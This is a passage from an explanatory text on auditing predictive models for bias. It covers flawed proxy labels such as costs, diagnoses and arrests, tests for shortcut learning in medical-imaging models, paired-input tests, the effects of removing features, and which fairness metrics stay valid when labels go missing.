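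Chronic conditions meet the second requirement better than the other two. Hospital records of illness are not calculated from costs, but both depend on the patient having seen a doctor, so someone who never seeks care has no bills and no diagnoses. If Black patients in the 2019 study were less likely to receive a diagnosis for an illness they had, the true gap in health was larger than the measured one. The clinical measurements help because they do not depend on a doctor's choice of diagnosis code, but they still depend on someone having ordered the tests.

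A reference measure that misses a larger share of cases in one group than in another can hide a gap completely. Suppose that among people with the same score, 50% of group B and 40% of group A have a disease. If doctors have diagnosed 70% of the cases in group B and 90% of those in group A, the records show rates of 35% for B and 36% for A, and the model appears to pass. If the diagnosis rates were reversed, the records would show 45% and 28%, and the auditor would find a gap of 17 percentage points instead of the true 10.

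The safest reference measures come from a process that examines people regardless of the model's score, their past records or their decision to seek help. Examples include France's random checks on benefit claims and health surveys that give everybody the same blood test. When measuring everyone would cost too much, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, suggest collecting the true outcome for a smaller group. This sample may be large enough to test a model even if it is too small to train one. An experiment on the 2019 health-care data compared the three candidate labels using just 1,024 patients, with equal numbers from each racial group (*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*).

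### Diabetes: blood tests and doctors' diagnoses

Access to care affects whether people with diabetes are diagnosed. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) cites an estimate that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. Doctors may recommend a screening test to anyone whose estimated risk is above 1.5%. If an insured and an uninsured person both have a true risk of 2%, and these percentages apply to them, a model trained on diagnoses will estimate about 1.7% for the insured person and 1.4% for the uninsured person, so only the insured person will be offered a test.

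Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, used a US health survey that asks participants about past diagnoses and tests their blood to examine the problem. Using data on about 18,000 adults from 2011 to 2018, they trained a model to predict whether a doctor had ever diagnosed a person with diabetes, based on age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. They then compared the model's scores with a fuller measure that counted anyone with either a diagnosis or a positive blood test as having diabetes.

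The model inevitably underestimated the risk for every group, because the fuller measure includes all the diagnosed cases and others. More importantly, the shortfall was larger for Black, Asian and Hispanic people than for White people, so members of these groups were more likely to have diabetes than White people with the same score. The model already used race and ethnicity as inputs, so adding them could not have solved the problem.

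How much such a gap matters depends on whether it changes decisions. Coots and colleagues used the same survey to compare diabetes models with and without race, both trained on the fuller measure. The model without race was badly miscalibrated, yet 94% of people received the same screening recommendation from both. Most of the remaining 6% were close to the 1.5% threshold, where the benefits and drawbacks of screening roughly balance. An auditor should therefore report the size of the gap near the cut-off and how many people's treatment would change. The stakes were higher in the health-care study because the programme had few places and the gap at the cut-off was a whole chronic condition.

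Evidence from Britain shows why an auditor should not guess which group's illnesses are missing from the records. All participants in UK Biobank, a research database, had their blood tested when they enrolled between 2006 and 2010, whether or not a doctor thought they needed it. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, linked the results to the medical records of 186,449 participants. The disease was missing from the records of 19% of those whose results were in the range for diabetes, 32% of those in the range for kidney disease and 62% of those in the range for anaemia.

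Anaemia was recorded more often for non-white participants and for those in the most deprived areas, the opposite of what unequal access to care might suggest. Among people with anaemia-range results and no earlier record, the share who received a diagnosis or treatment within five years was 14 percentage points higher for non-white than for white participants. More severe anaemia did not explain the difference. The difference may be reversed for diabetes, since non-white participants were diagnosed more slowly after adjustment for other characteristics.

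Checking models against later diagnoses does not solve the problem either. Jeong and colleagues trained models to choose which undiagnosed people to test. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23–29% fewer people with disease-range results than models trained on the blood tests. Among their anaemia models of one type, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people whose blood already showed anaemia.

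Blood tests also have limits, because levels change and a single abnormal result is not a diagnosis. When UK Biobank retested 452 people who had anaemia-range results at enrolment and remained undiagnosed, only 26% were still in that range. Some of the "missed" cases were probably mild or temporary. This kind of error distorts a comparison less if it affects both groups alike, but the auditor needs a reason to think it does.

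### Arrest as a proxy for offending

Researchers have no equivalent of a blood test for crime, so they have to infer how arrests relate to offences from indirect evidence. The relationship varies with the type of crime. Two studies compared arrests or tickets with a measure that did not come from the police. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite one from Seattle, which used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. It found that Black people who delivered drugs were more likely to be arrested than White people who did, because of where the police concentrated their resources. The other study estimated speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that the rate of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even where drivers sped equally often.

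Police have less discretion over arrests for violent crime, and some criminologists regard these arrests as a nearly unbiased measure of offending. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), which calls label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning, notes evidence that violent-crime arrests may not be substantially racially biased. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. They included only incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White, and calculated how often an arrest followed.

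| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All of these | 56% | 42% |

For robbery and assault, the gap is the reverse of the one for drug offences. If a White and a Black defendant were equally likely to commit a simple assault, a model trained on these arrests would rate the White defendant as the higher risk. The table also shows that only about a quarter of reported rapes led to an arrest, so a model that predicts arrest will severely underestimate the risk from sex offenders, whatever their race.

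Much of the racial gap in arrest rates came from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, the figures were 54% and 57%. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but combining the areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points. A model trained and used only in Memphis might therefore have little racial bias from this source, while one trained on all of Tennessee could have considerable bias. An auditor should check the label in the places where the model will operate.

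Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower arrest rates in areas with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, or residents with good reason to distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data cannot confirm either explanation. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the size, and sometimes the direction, of the estimated effect of the offender's race depended on which crimes they included.

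The reference measure is also weak, because the police compiled it. It omits unreported crimes, relies on victims' descriptions of offenders, and lists most Hispanic people as White. Police forces may also differ in which incidents they record, which could explain some of the variation between places. The records have no identifier linking an offender's crimes, so nobody can use them to run the equal-score test on a defendant's risk score. They show how arrests relate to reported offences on average, which is enough to cast doubt on the label but not to correct it. The COMPAS dispute relied on records covering many types of crime, and these findings give no single direction in which to adjust them.

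### A causal test for label bias

A model that lacks an important input can fail the equal-score test even if its label is sound. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) defines label bias in a way that an auditor can use to distinguish a missing input from a biased label.

First, train a model to predict the suspect label as accurately as possible for each group, using group membership as an input. Call its score *R*\*. Because the model knows each person's group, equal scores should correspond to equal average labels in both groups, and the auditor can check that they do. Then compare the intended outcome at equal scores. The label is biased if

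E[*Y* | *R*\*, group A] ≠ E[*Y* | *R*\*, group B]

This model predicts the label as well as it can with group membership as an input, so a remaining gap cannot come from leaving group membership out. The model is only for this test, and an organisation that may not use race in its decisions would not deploy it.

In practice *Y* is unobserved, so the auditor has to use a reference measure in its place. How to interpret the result depends on whether that measure is a consequence or a cause of the intended outcome. A consequence, such as the medical costs that result from illness, is an unbiased measure if it does not vary with group membership among people with the same true outcome. If the auditor instead uses a cause, such as high blood pressure in place of a later stroke, the measure is unbiased if people with the same blood pressure have the same rate of strokes in both groups.

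| Reference measure | If it differs between groups at equal scores | If it does not differ |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased consequence of the outcome | The outcome differs too | The outcome does not differ, under further assumptions |
| Unbiased cause of the outcome | The outcome differs too, under further assumptions | The outcome does not differ |
| Biased measure of either kind | No conclusion about the outcome | The outcome does differ, under further assumptions |

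The bottom right entry describes the health-care model. Because costs were a biased measure of health, the close match in costs at equal scores was a warning sign.

The "further assumptions" include faithfulness, which means that separate effects do not happen to cancel out, as the biased label and the substitute use of gender could in the admissions experiment. Another assumption is that the reference measure carries enough information about the outcome. If illness has only a faint effect on the measure, two groups may look alike on it even though one is much sicker. Mhasawade and colleagues leave a full statement of these conditions to future work.

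One test of this approach used simulated data, in which the true outcome was known. A model trained on a biased label showed no gap between groups on that label but a clear gap on the true outcome. Two unbiased reference measures also showed the gap, although it appeared smaller on the noisier one. A small gap on a noisy reference measure may therefore reflect a large gap in the outcome.

The researchers then used an artificial dataset that Obermeyer's team had modeled on its patient records and released. They treated costs as the suspect label and chronic conditions as the unbiased reference. Their first model predicted costs without using race. At equal scores, White patients had somewhat higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions. An auditor who trusted the cost label would have concluded that the model overestimated Black patients' costs and might have added race to the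 model to correct the error.

Adding race to the model brought Black and White patients' costs into line at the hospital's threshold for referral to a doctor, but widened the gap in chronic conditions between them. The model predicted lower costs for Black patients than for White patients with similar records, so it lowered Black patients' scores. Improving calibration on a biased label can thus increase the harm to the group that the label already disadvantages.

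The test requires at least one unbiased measure, and the data alone are not enough to tell which one it is. Someone who trusted costs as the measure could read the same figures as evidence that doctors recorded too many conditions for Black patients or too few for White patients. The evidence against that reading comes from outside the dataset. It includes evidence of unequal access to care, as well as the blood tests and other clinical measurements in the original study. Mhasawade and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can identify a biased label when every available measure might be biased.

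## Testing whether the model relies on shortcuts

A model trained on a sound label can still rely on a shortcut. *ShortKit-ML* (2026), a paper on a toolkit that combines several shortcut-detection methods, mentions radiology models that relied on chest drains. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that recognises drains may do well on patients already in treatment and miss those who still need it. For protected groups, the main worry is that a model uses signs of age, race or sex in place of evidence about the person.

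A gap in error rates between groups does not show that a model relies on a shortcut. Suppose a model detects fluid around the lungs in 90% of the younger patients who have it but only 75% of the older ones. The model may be using age as a shortcut, but older patients may also have other conditions that make the fluid harder to see. In that case, the gap would remain even if the model used only the appearance of the lungs. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, give other possible causes. A disease may look different in one group, or the training data may contain too few patients from that group or label them less accurately. Removing signs of age from the model would not fix any of these problems.

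Using a trait is sometimes acceptable. Breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a model that ignored these facts could be less accurate. Brown and colleagues therefore say a model is taking a shortcut only if using the trait affects fairness without considerably improving performance. They leave the user to decide what "considerably" means.

### Encoding is not use

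An image model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and its last step combines those numbers into a score. To test whether the numbers encode a trait such as age, researchers freeze the model and train a small second model, called a probe, to predict the trait from the numbers. If the probe succeeds, the first model encodes the trait.

That does not mean the trait affects the score. Imagine two models whose internal numbers include one for signs of fluid and one for age:

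score of model 1 = 1.0 × fluid + 0 × age

score of model 2 = 0.7 × fluid + 0.3 × age

A probe can read age equally well from both models, but only model 2 uses it.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, found almost this situation in real models. They trained one model to detect fluid around the lungs on 10,000 chest X-rays, in which 99.5% of the women had fluid and 99.5% of the men did not. They trained another on equal numbers of women and men with and without fluid. Given a random woman and man, a probe correctly identified which was which 92.4% of the time from the first model's internal numbers and 90.9% of the time from the second's, but the first model did far worse on women without fluid and men with it. With a different type of network, the probe's success rates differed more, at 87.7% and 75.8%,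 so encoding can carry some information about shortcuts but is too unreliable to serve as the test.

### Shortcut testing step by step

Brown and colleagues test for shortcuts by changing how strongly a model encodes a trait and checking whether its fairness changes too. They developed the method on a public dataset of chest X-rays, with age as the trait.

They first chose a measure of unfairness. For patients with the condition, they fitted a curve showing how the chance of a positive prediction changes with age, and they did the same for patients without it. The two slopes describe how the true and false positive rates vary with age. Ignoring plus and minus signs, the measure is

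unfairness = ½ × (slope for patients with the condition + slope for patients without it)

A value of 0 means that neither rate rises or falls steadily with age. Brown and colleagues translate a value of 0.01 into a difference of about 10.5% per decade, since e^(0.01 × 10) = 1.105. Strictly, this is a difference in the odds of a positive prediction.

Next, they measured how strongly the model encoded age by testing how accurately a probe could predict a patient's age. For the ordinary model that detected fluid, the probe was wrong by 11.9 years on average. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a model trained specifically to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The ordinary model therefore encoded age, but weakly.

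The researchers then trained many versions of the model with a second output that predicted age. Strengthening the training signal from this output pushed the internal values shared by both outputs to carry more information about age, while reversing the signal pushed them to carry less. The researchers trained five versions at each of 25 signal settings, starting each version from different random values. The resulting 125 models ranged from encoding almost no information about age to encoding nearly as much as the specialised age model.

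Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness across the versions, leaving out any that performed too badly to be useful. Age is probably serving as a shortcut if the versions that encode it more strongly are also consistently less fair. If fairness doesn't change with the strength of the encoding, the encoding is probably incidental.

### Results for X-rays and skin conditions

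To check that the method works, Brown and colleagues ran it on data where they had made shortcuts more or less likely. In the original data, patients with fluid were 51.3 years old on average and those without it 48.2. The researchers created a biased dataset, with a difference of 11.2 years, by dropping some older patients without fluid and some younger patients with it. They also created a balanced dataset in which the ages roughly matched.

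The table includes two further tests, one on enlarged hearts and one on acne. Positive correlations mean that models with stronger encoding were less fair. (The paper reports the age correlations with the opposite sign, because it measures encoding by the probe's error.)

| Condition and data | Trait | Correlation between encoding and unfairness | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | Age | 0.22 | Yes |
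| Fluid around the lungs, biased data | Age | 0.67 | Yes |
| Fluid around the lungs, balanced data | Age | −0.12 | No |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 | Yes |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 | No |

The test detected the shortcut that the researchers had encouraged, and detected none when they had removed the link with age. Accuracy would have been a misleading guide because it was higher in the biased data, where age had become a useful clue. The ordinary model ranked a patient with fluid above one without it 90.1% of the time in the biased data, compared with 88.2% in the original data. Reversing the age signal roughly halved the unfairness in the biased data and reduced accuracy only slightly. Balancing the data worked better, making the model fairer than the original without reducing accuracy.

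The same experiment shows that a model's encoding of age is alone a poor guide to its disparity across ages. Brown and colleagues compared models from which a probe could predict age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The average disparity was 1.6% per decade of age for models trained on balanced data and 47% per decade for those trained on biased data.

For enlarged hearts, the researchers used another set of X-rays, taken from patients who identified as Black or White. Models that encoded race more strongly treated the two groups less equally. Some of the alternative versions were fairer than the ordinary model and just as accurate, so a developer could have used one of them instead.

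Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was not the main cause of the acne model's unfairness, because changing how strongly the model encoded age did not consistently change its fairness. A shortcut had seemed the obvious explanation because patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than patients with other skin conditions, the model encoded age strongly, and it missed acne much more often in older patients. Its unfairness score was between one and a half and two times the average in the biased X-ray data.

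That conclusion is open to doubt because the correlation for acne (0.18) is close to the one for fluid in the original data (0.22), which the researchers counted as a shortcut. Significance also depends on how many models researchers choose to train, and a correlation of 0.18 would be significant across 150 models. The test shows whether a relationship is statistically detectable, but not how much of the unfairness the shortcut causes. An auditor should therefore also look at how much fairer the models become as encoding falls.

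The method also has practical limits. The auditor needs the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model many times, so most outsiders can't use it. The retrained versions must cover a wide range of encoding, and random differences between training runs can hide the effect. The measure of unfairness is also unreliable when groups are small.

Biased labels can also make the test inaccurate, because errors are measured against those labels. Suppose doctors overlook fluid more often in one group. A model that ignores group membership will flag some members of that group who have fluid but no diagnosis. These correct findings will count as false positives, so the model may score as less fair than one that has learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes.

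### Whether the repair survives at a new hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers try to remove a shortcut. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, covering four diagnostic tasks, four traits or combinations of traits, and six training methods. They then tested the models on five other X-ray collections, including ones from California, Spain and Vietnam.

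Ordinary training produced large gaps between groups. For example, the share of enlarged hearts that the models missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Several methods closed this gap at the original hospital with little loss of overall accuracy. One gives more weight during training to the group the model does worst on. Another trains a second network to predict a patient's group from the model's internal representations, and adjusts the model until those predictions fail.

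Yang and colleagues also found that models with stronger encoding had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise a healthy X-ray, and 0.71 for race when it was to detect fluid. These results seem to contradict those of Brown and colleagues because the two studies made different comparisons. Yang and colleagues compared models trained on the same data, where stronger encoding often went with more use of the trait, while Brown and colleagues found that encoding was a poor guide across models trained on different data. An auditor with a single finished model has nothing to compare it with, so a high probe score remains hard to interpret.

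The repairs had drawbacks. In recognising healthy X-rays, models with more equal error rates tended to have less equal calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 between the two gaps for age and −0.64 for race. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable when base rates differ. The models with more equal error rates also did worse on some other performance measures.

Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate at new hospitals too, but fairness often did not carry over. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and trait, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in another 3 the relation was positive but weak. The correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere ranged from 0.98 for fluid, compared across age groups, to −0.50 for collapsed lungs, compared between White men and Black women. Only the Boston and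 Californian collections recorded race, so the evidence on racial gaps comes from a single new site.

A simple sum helps to explain how a fair model can become unfair when it moves:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + (change in group A's error rate − change in group B's error rate)

In one case, Yang and colleagues trained a model in California to recognise healthy X-rays. There, it wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Nearly all of that gap came from the larger increase for women after the move, so an audit at the first hospital could not have found it.

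A developer often has to choose a model before seeing any data from the places that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared ways of making this choice across 42 combinations of new dataset, task and trait. On average, choosing the model that encoded the trait least led to smaller gaps at the new sites than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Measuring encoding can help a developer choose between models of similar accuracy, although it cannot prove that any of them uses a shortcut. This method does not guarantee a small gap, so the new hospital still has to test the model on its own patients.

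### Finding the shortcut in the image

Neither study shows which part of an X-ray the model uses. Attribution methods estimate this by scoring each part of an image on how much it contributed to the prediction. Auditors usually display the scores as a coloured map and look for anything suspicious, such as a bright spot over a hospital's metal token. This works poorly for sex or race, because a network can predict them from patterns that people cannot see.

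Achara and colleagues' method, OSCAR, replaces this inspection with a calculation that uses three models. One is the model under audit. The second is a reference model for the same task, trained on data in which the trait and the label are roughly unrelated. The third predicts the trait itself. OSCAR divides every image into the same regions, ranks the regions by their importance to each model, and takes the median rank of each region across all images. It then asks whether the audited model and the trait model emphasise the same regions to a greater extent than the reference model can explain. If *r* is the correlation between two models' rankings, the measure is

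partial correlation = [*r*(audited, trait) − *r*(audited, reference) × *r*(trait, reference)] ÷ √{[1 − *r*(audited, reference)²] × [1 − *r*(trait, reference)²]}

If the three correlations are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, in order of first appearance, the partial correlation is (0.7 − 0.3) ÷ √(0.64 × 0.75) = 0.58. Much of the similarity between the audited model and the trait model therefore remains after allowing for the reference.

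Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, in which they created a strong link between the label and gender or sex. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As they added more people who broke the pattern, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces, so OSCAR can distinguish a strong shortcut from a weak one. But the links they created were far stronger than most that occur naturally, so the results are less informative about subtle shortcuts.

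They also tried to use the maps to repair the models without retraining, by reducing the influence of regions linked to the trait and increasing that of regions linked to the task. For one model that identified blond hair, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75%. Adjusting random regions by the same amounts left it at 21%. The same repair raised worst-group accuracy for a chest X-ray model only from 26% to 30%, and slightly harmed another. In the face photographs, signs of gender were mostly in areas such as the lower face, away from the hair. In the X-rays, signs of sex were spread across the image, perhaps partly because of shadows from breast tissue, and were harder to separate from signs of disease.

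A single map for a whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore made a separate map for each image and used software to sort the maps into eight recurring patterns. An auditor can check who appears in the images that best fit each pattern and how often the model is wrong about them. Among the ten face photographs that best matched one pattern, nine were of men, eight showed blond hair, and the model was wrong about nine. Blond men were rare in the training data, so they are the group a gender shortcut would be expected to harm.

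The researchers then covered parts of the images to test whether the regions highlighted on the maps mattered. In chest X-rays, covering the regions most relevant to the task reduced one model's accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Covering an equal area of the regions linked to the shortcut raised accuracy by 1.1 points and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups by 7.3 points. In images of tissue samples, covering the shortcut regions lowered accuracy and widened the gap. The shortcut there was the medical centre that supplied the sample. The centre can affect the colour and texture of the whole image, so there may have been no separate region to cover.

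The researchers also adjusted the models' internal numbers in five rounds, recalculating the maps each time. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best- and worst-served of four groups. The last column shows the gap for a new model they trained on balanced data.

| Task | Source of the shortcut | Gap before the repair | Gap after five rounds | Gap with balanced training |
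|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying blond hair | Gender | 24 | 14 | 7 |
| Detecting fluid around the lungs | Sex | 37 | 17 | 10 |
| Telling land birds from water birds | Background | 42 | 24 | 6 |
| Detecting tumours in tissue samples | Medical centre | 32 | 25 | 11 |
| Detecting melanoma | Source of the image | 38 | 32 | 14 |

The repair reduced every gap, but balanced training worked better each time. Since the method needs a reference model trained on roughly balanced data, an auditor who can run it already has a fairer model. The method is mainly useful for showing where a shortcut lies and which images to inspect.

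Auditors have to read all these maps with caution, because two models may emphasise the same region for different reasons, and the reference model may use shortcuts of its own. The comparison also assumes that the images line up, so that the same square covers roughly the same part of the body in each. The auditor has to name the trait in advance, so the maps will not reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought to look for.

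### Paired inputs

If a model takes text as input, an auditor can change the suspected signal directly. In a paired-input test, the auditor makes two versions of a document that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as the applicant's name and pronouns, and compares the model's scores. Economists have long sent fictitious applications to employers to study them in the same way.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive because both versions have the same qualifications. Suppose an auditor creates 200 pairs and the male version scores 0.3 points higher on average. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1.5, then

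*z* = 0.3 ÷ (1.5 ÷ √200) = 2.8

which is clearly significant. If the auditor instead compared 200 real men with 200 real women, whose scores have a standard deviation of 3, the same average gap would give

*z* = 0.3 ÷ (3 × √(2/200)) = 1.0

which could easily be chance.

An average can hide what happens at the cut-off, so the auditor should also count the decisions that change. In this example, both versions might get the same decision in 186 pairs, while only the male version succeeds in 12 and only the female version succeeds in 2. If gender made no difference, a split of the 14 changed decisions at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. Some language models give different answers to the same text, so the auditor should also submit identical copies and count how often their decisions differ.

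A paired test can show that a model responds to a signal, but finding out why takes another experiment. In their 2026 admissions study, Isley and colleagues could attribute the model's small preference for female applicants to missing information only after trying richer inputs.

The measured effect depends on how convincingly the auditor changes the signal. Isley and colleagues switched enough cues to change the model's estimate of an applicant's gender almost completely. If changing only the first name moved that estimate 30% of the way, the test would detect about 30% of the effect of a biased label.

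A model can also pass a paired test and still be harmful. The admissions model built on 396 criteria barely responded to gender cues, but that isn't evidence that its label was fair.

Paired tests are harder to design for models that use tabular data. Changing the recorded sex of a patient with a history of pregnancy creates an impossible patient, and the model's score for that patient is weak evidence of how it scores real ones. Changing a postcode changes a proxy for race, but it may also change the distance to work or the risk of flooding, which may be legitimate reasons for a different score. In these cases, removing the input altogether often makes more sense.

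### Removing a feature

An auditor can remove a feature in two ways. Shuffling its values among people while leaving the model unchanged shows how much that model depends on the feature. Retraining without the feature shows how a new model would perform if the organisation stopped collecting that data. The results may differ a great deal. If a model uses postcode heavily, shuffling the postcodes will make its predictions less accurate, but a retrained model may recover most of the same information from income and school attended.

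In either case, the auditor has to decide what to measure the predictions against. Developers normally keep a feature if it improves prediction of the label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues call this the "kitchen sink" approach and show that it can fail when the label is a proxy.

One study used the artificial patient records that Obermeyer's team had released after studying a health-care model that predicted costs. It compared two models that predicted future costs. One used 150 features, including past costs, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 features that described current health. The researchers then counted how many of the patients each model chose went on to have at least three chronic diseases. Whatever the number of places in the programme, the smaller model found more of these patients and selected more Black patients. Both models had the same flawed label, but the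 smaller one lacked past spending and demographic details, so it had less information for predicting the part of cost that was unrelated to illness.

### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

A little algebra shows when this happens. Suppose a developer is thinking of adding a feature to a model. Only the part of the new feature that the existing ones cannot predict matters, because the model already has the rest. Let *V* be the variance of that part, *p* its covariance with the proxy label, and *q* its covariance with the intended outcome. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

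A linear model trained on the label will add (*p* ÷ *V*) × (the new part) to each prediction. The average squared error then changes as follows:

change in error on the proxy label = −*p*² ÷ *V*

change in error on the intended outcome = *p* × (*p* − 2*q*) ÷ *V*

The first expression is never positive, so in a large enough dataset an extra feature never makes predictions of the label worse. The second is positive whenever *p* and *q* have opposite signs, which is the rule Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give for leaving a feature out. It is also positive when the signs are the same but *q* is less than half of *p*. A feature can therefore do harm even if its weight has the right sign, because the model fits that weight to the label, and it may be much too large for the outcome. This wider condition assumes that the label and the outcome are on the same scale.

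Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simplified model of crime, in which heavier policing leads to more arrests for the same behaviour. All quantities have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In the simplest version, people offend equally often in every neighbourhood, and

past arrests = 0.4 × policing + 0.4 × past offending + chance

future arrests = 0.4 × policing + 0.4 × future offending + chance

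Past and future offending have a correlation of 0.4. A developer who already uses past arrests to predict future arrests considers adding the level of policing in each person's neighbourhood.

The covariance between past arrests and policing is 0.4, so *V* = 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Past and future arrests have a covariance of 0.4² + 0.4³ = 0.224, which gives *p* = 0.4 − 0.224 × 0.4 = 0.31. Policing has no direct relation to future offending, and past arrests have a covariance of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 with it, so *q* = 0 − 0.16 × 0.4 = −0.064, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also derive. The signs are opposite, so adding policing will make predictions of offending worse. These are the average squared errors:

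| Prediction based on | Error on future arrests | Error on future offending |
|---|---|---|
| The average for everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and policing | 0.84 | 1.14 |

The larger model is clearly the best at predicting arrests, but at predicting offending it is worse than giving everybody the same score.

An example shows why *q* is negative. Two people have three past arrests each, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other in a lightly policed one. The first person probably committed fewer offences for the same record, and so is less likely to offend in future. But that person is more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on arrests gives them the higher score. If a protected group lives mainly in heavily policed areas, the extra feature raises its members' scores when it should lower them.

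The result changes if people in heavily policed areas actually offend more. In the simplified model, policing and future offending stop having opposite signs once the direct effect of neighbourhood on offending reaches about 0.09. Under the wider condition, however, adding policing still makes predictions of offending worse until that effect reaches about 0.38, which is almost as large as the effect of policing on arrests.

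Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra information generally helps if the label differs from the outcome only by random error unrelated to the features, so these results do not mean that smaller models are always better. The harm arises when a feature predicts the error in the label, as policing does here.

The researchers repeated the exercise with real records of 25,918 people arrested for serious offences in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted new arrests from age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. There was no record of who actually reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending under different assumptions. The model without district data predicted reoffending better if people in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with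 the same record, while the model with district data did better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. It is impossible to tell from the arrest records alone which assumption is true.

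## What can be learned when no better measure exists

Auditors often have no blood test or random sample to check the label against. They can still run group-level tests on the records, and some of those tests give the right answer despite the flawed label. Which tests do so depends on how the label is flawed, as two invented examples show.

### When labels go missing at random within each group

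Groups A and B each have 1,000 members. In each group, 500 people have a 60% chance of needing extra care and 500 have a 20% chance, so 400 members of each group need it. Doctors record the need for 90% of those who need care in group A but only 60% in group B. Within each group, chance alone determines whose need they miss. A model trained on the records gives each kind of person a score equal to their rate of recorded need, and the organisation selects everyone who scores at least 0.45.

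| People | Real chance of need | Score | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, higher need | 60% | 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54 | Yes |
| Group A, lower need | 20% | 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18 | No |
| Group B, higher need | 60% | 0.60 × 0.6 = 0.36 | No |
| Group B, lower need | 20% | 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12 | No |

The organisation selects 500 people from A and nobody from B, although the groups are equally needy. The model passes a calibration check against the records, because 54% of the people who score 0.54 have a label, 36% of those who score 0.36 have one, and so on.

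The true positive rate does expose the gap. Group A has 360 labels, 270 of them among the selected people, so its rate on the records is 75%. Its real rate is also 75%, because the organisation selects 300 of the 400 people in need. Group B's rate is zero on either basis. The missing labels make no difference because the recording rate, *r*, cancels out:

true positive rate on the records = (*r* × needy people selected) ÷ (*r* × all needy people)

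Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Fragility of Fairness* that this holds under two conditions. First, nobody without the need has a label. Second, among members of the same group who have the need, those the model selects are as likely to have a label as those it passes over.

Other measures can raise a false alarm under the same conditions. Suppose the organisation corrects its policy and selects the higher-need half of each group. It now treats the groups identically, but its treatment looks unequal in the records.

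| Measure | Group A, records | Group B, records | Both groups, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 36% | 42% | 33% |
| Precision | 54% | 36% | 60% |

Precision measured on the records is the real precision multiplied by the recording rate, so it looks much worse for group B. An auditor who relied on it might conclude that the organisation had lowered its standards for B, and recommend going back to the old policy. The false positive rate is also wrong, because some of the selected people without a label do need care.

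Labels can also err in the other direction. A benefits agency might record every real fraud but also label some honest claimants as fraudulent. Fawkes and colleagues show that if those false labels fall at random within each group, the false positive rate is the one that stays correct. If a label has both kinds of error, neither rate is reliable.

Selection rates can be calculated without outcome labels, so *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves them out of its analysis of missing outcomes. But selection rates provide no information about who needs help.

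Even a correct true positive rate does not show what caused a gap. If doctors recorded every case in group B, and its members really had a 36% or 12% chance of need, the records would look the same and the gap would still be 75 points. The label would then be sound, and the gap would come from applying one cut-off to groups with different needs.

### When labels depend on something the model uses

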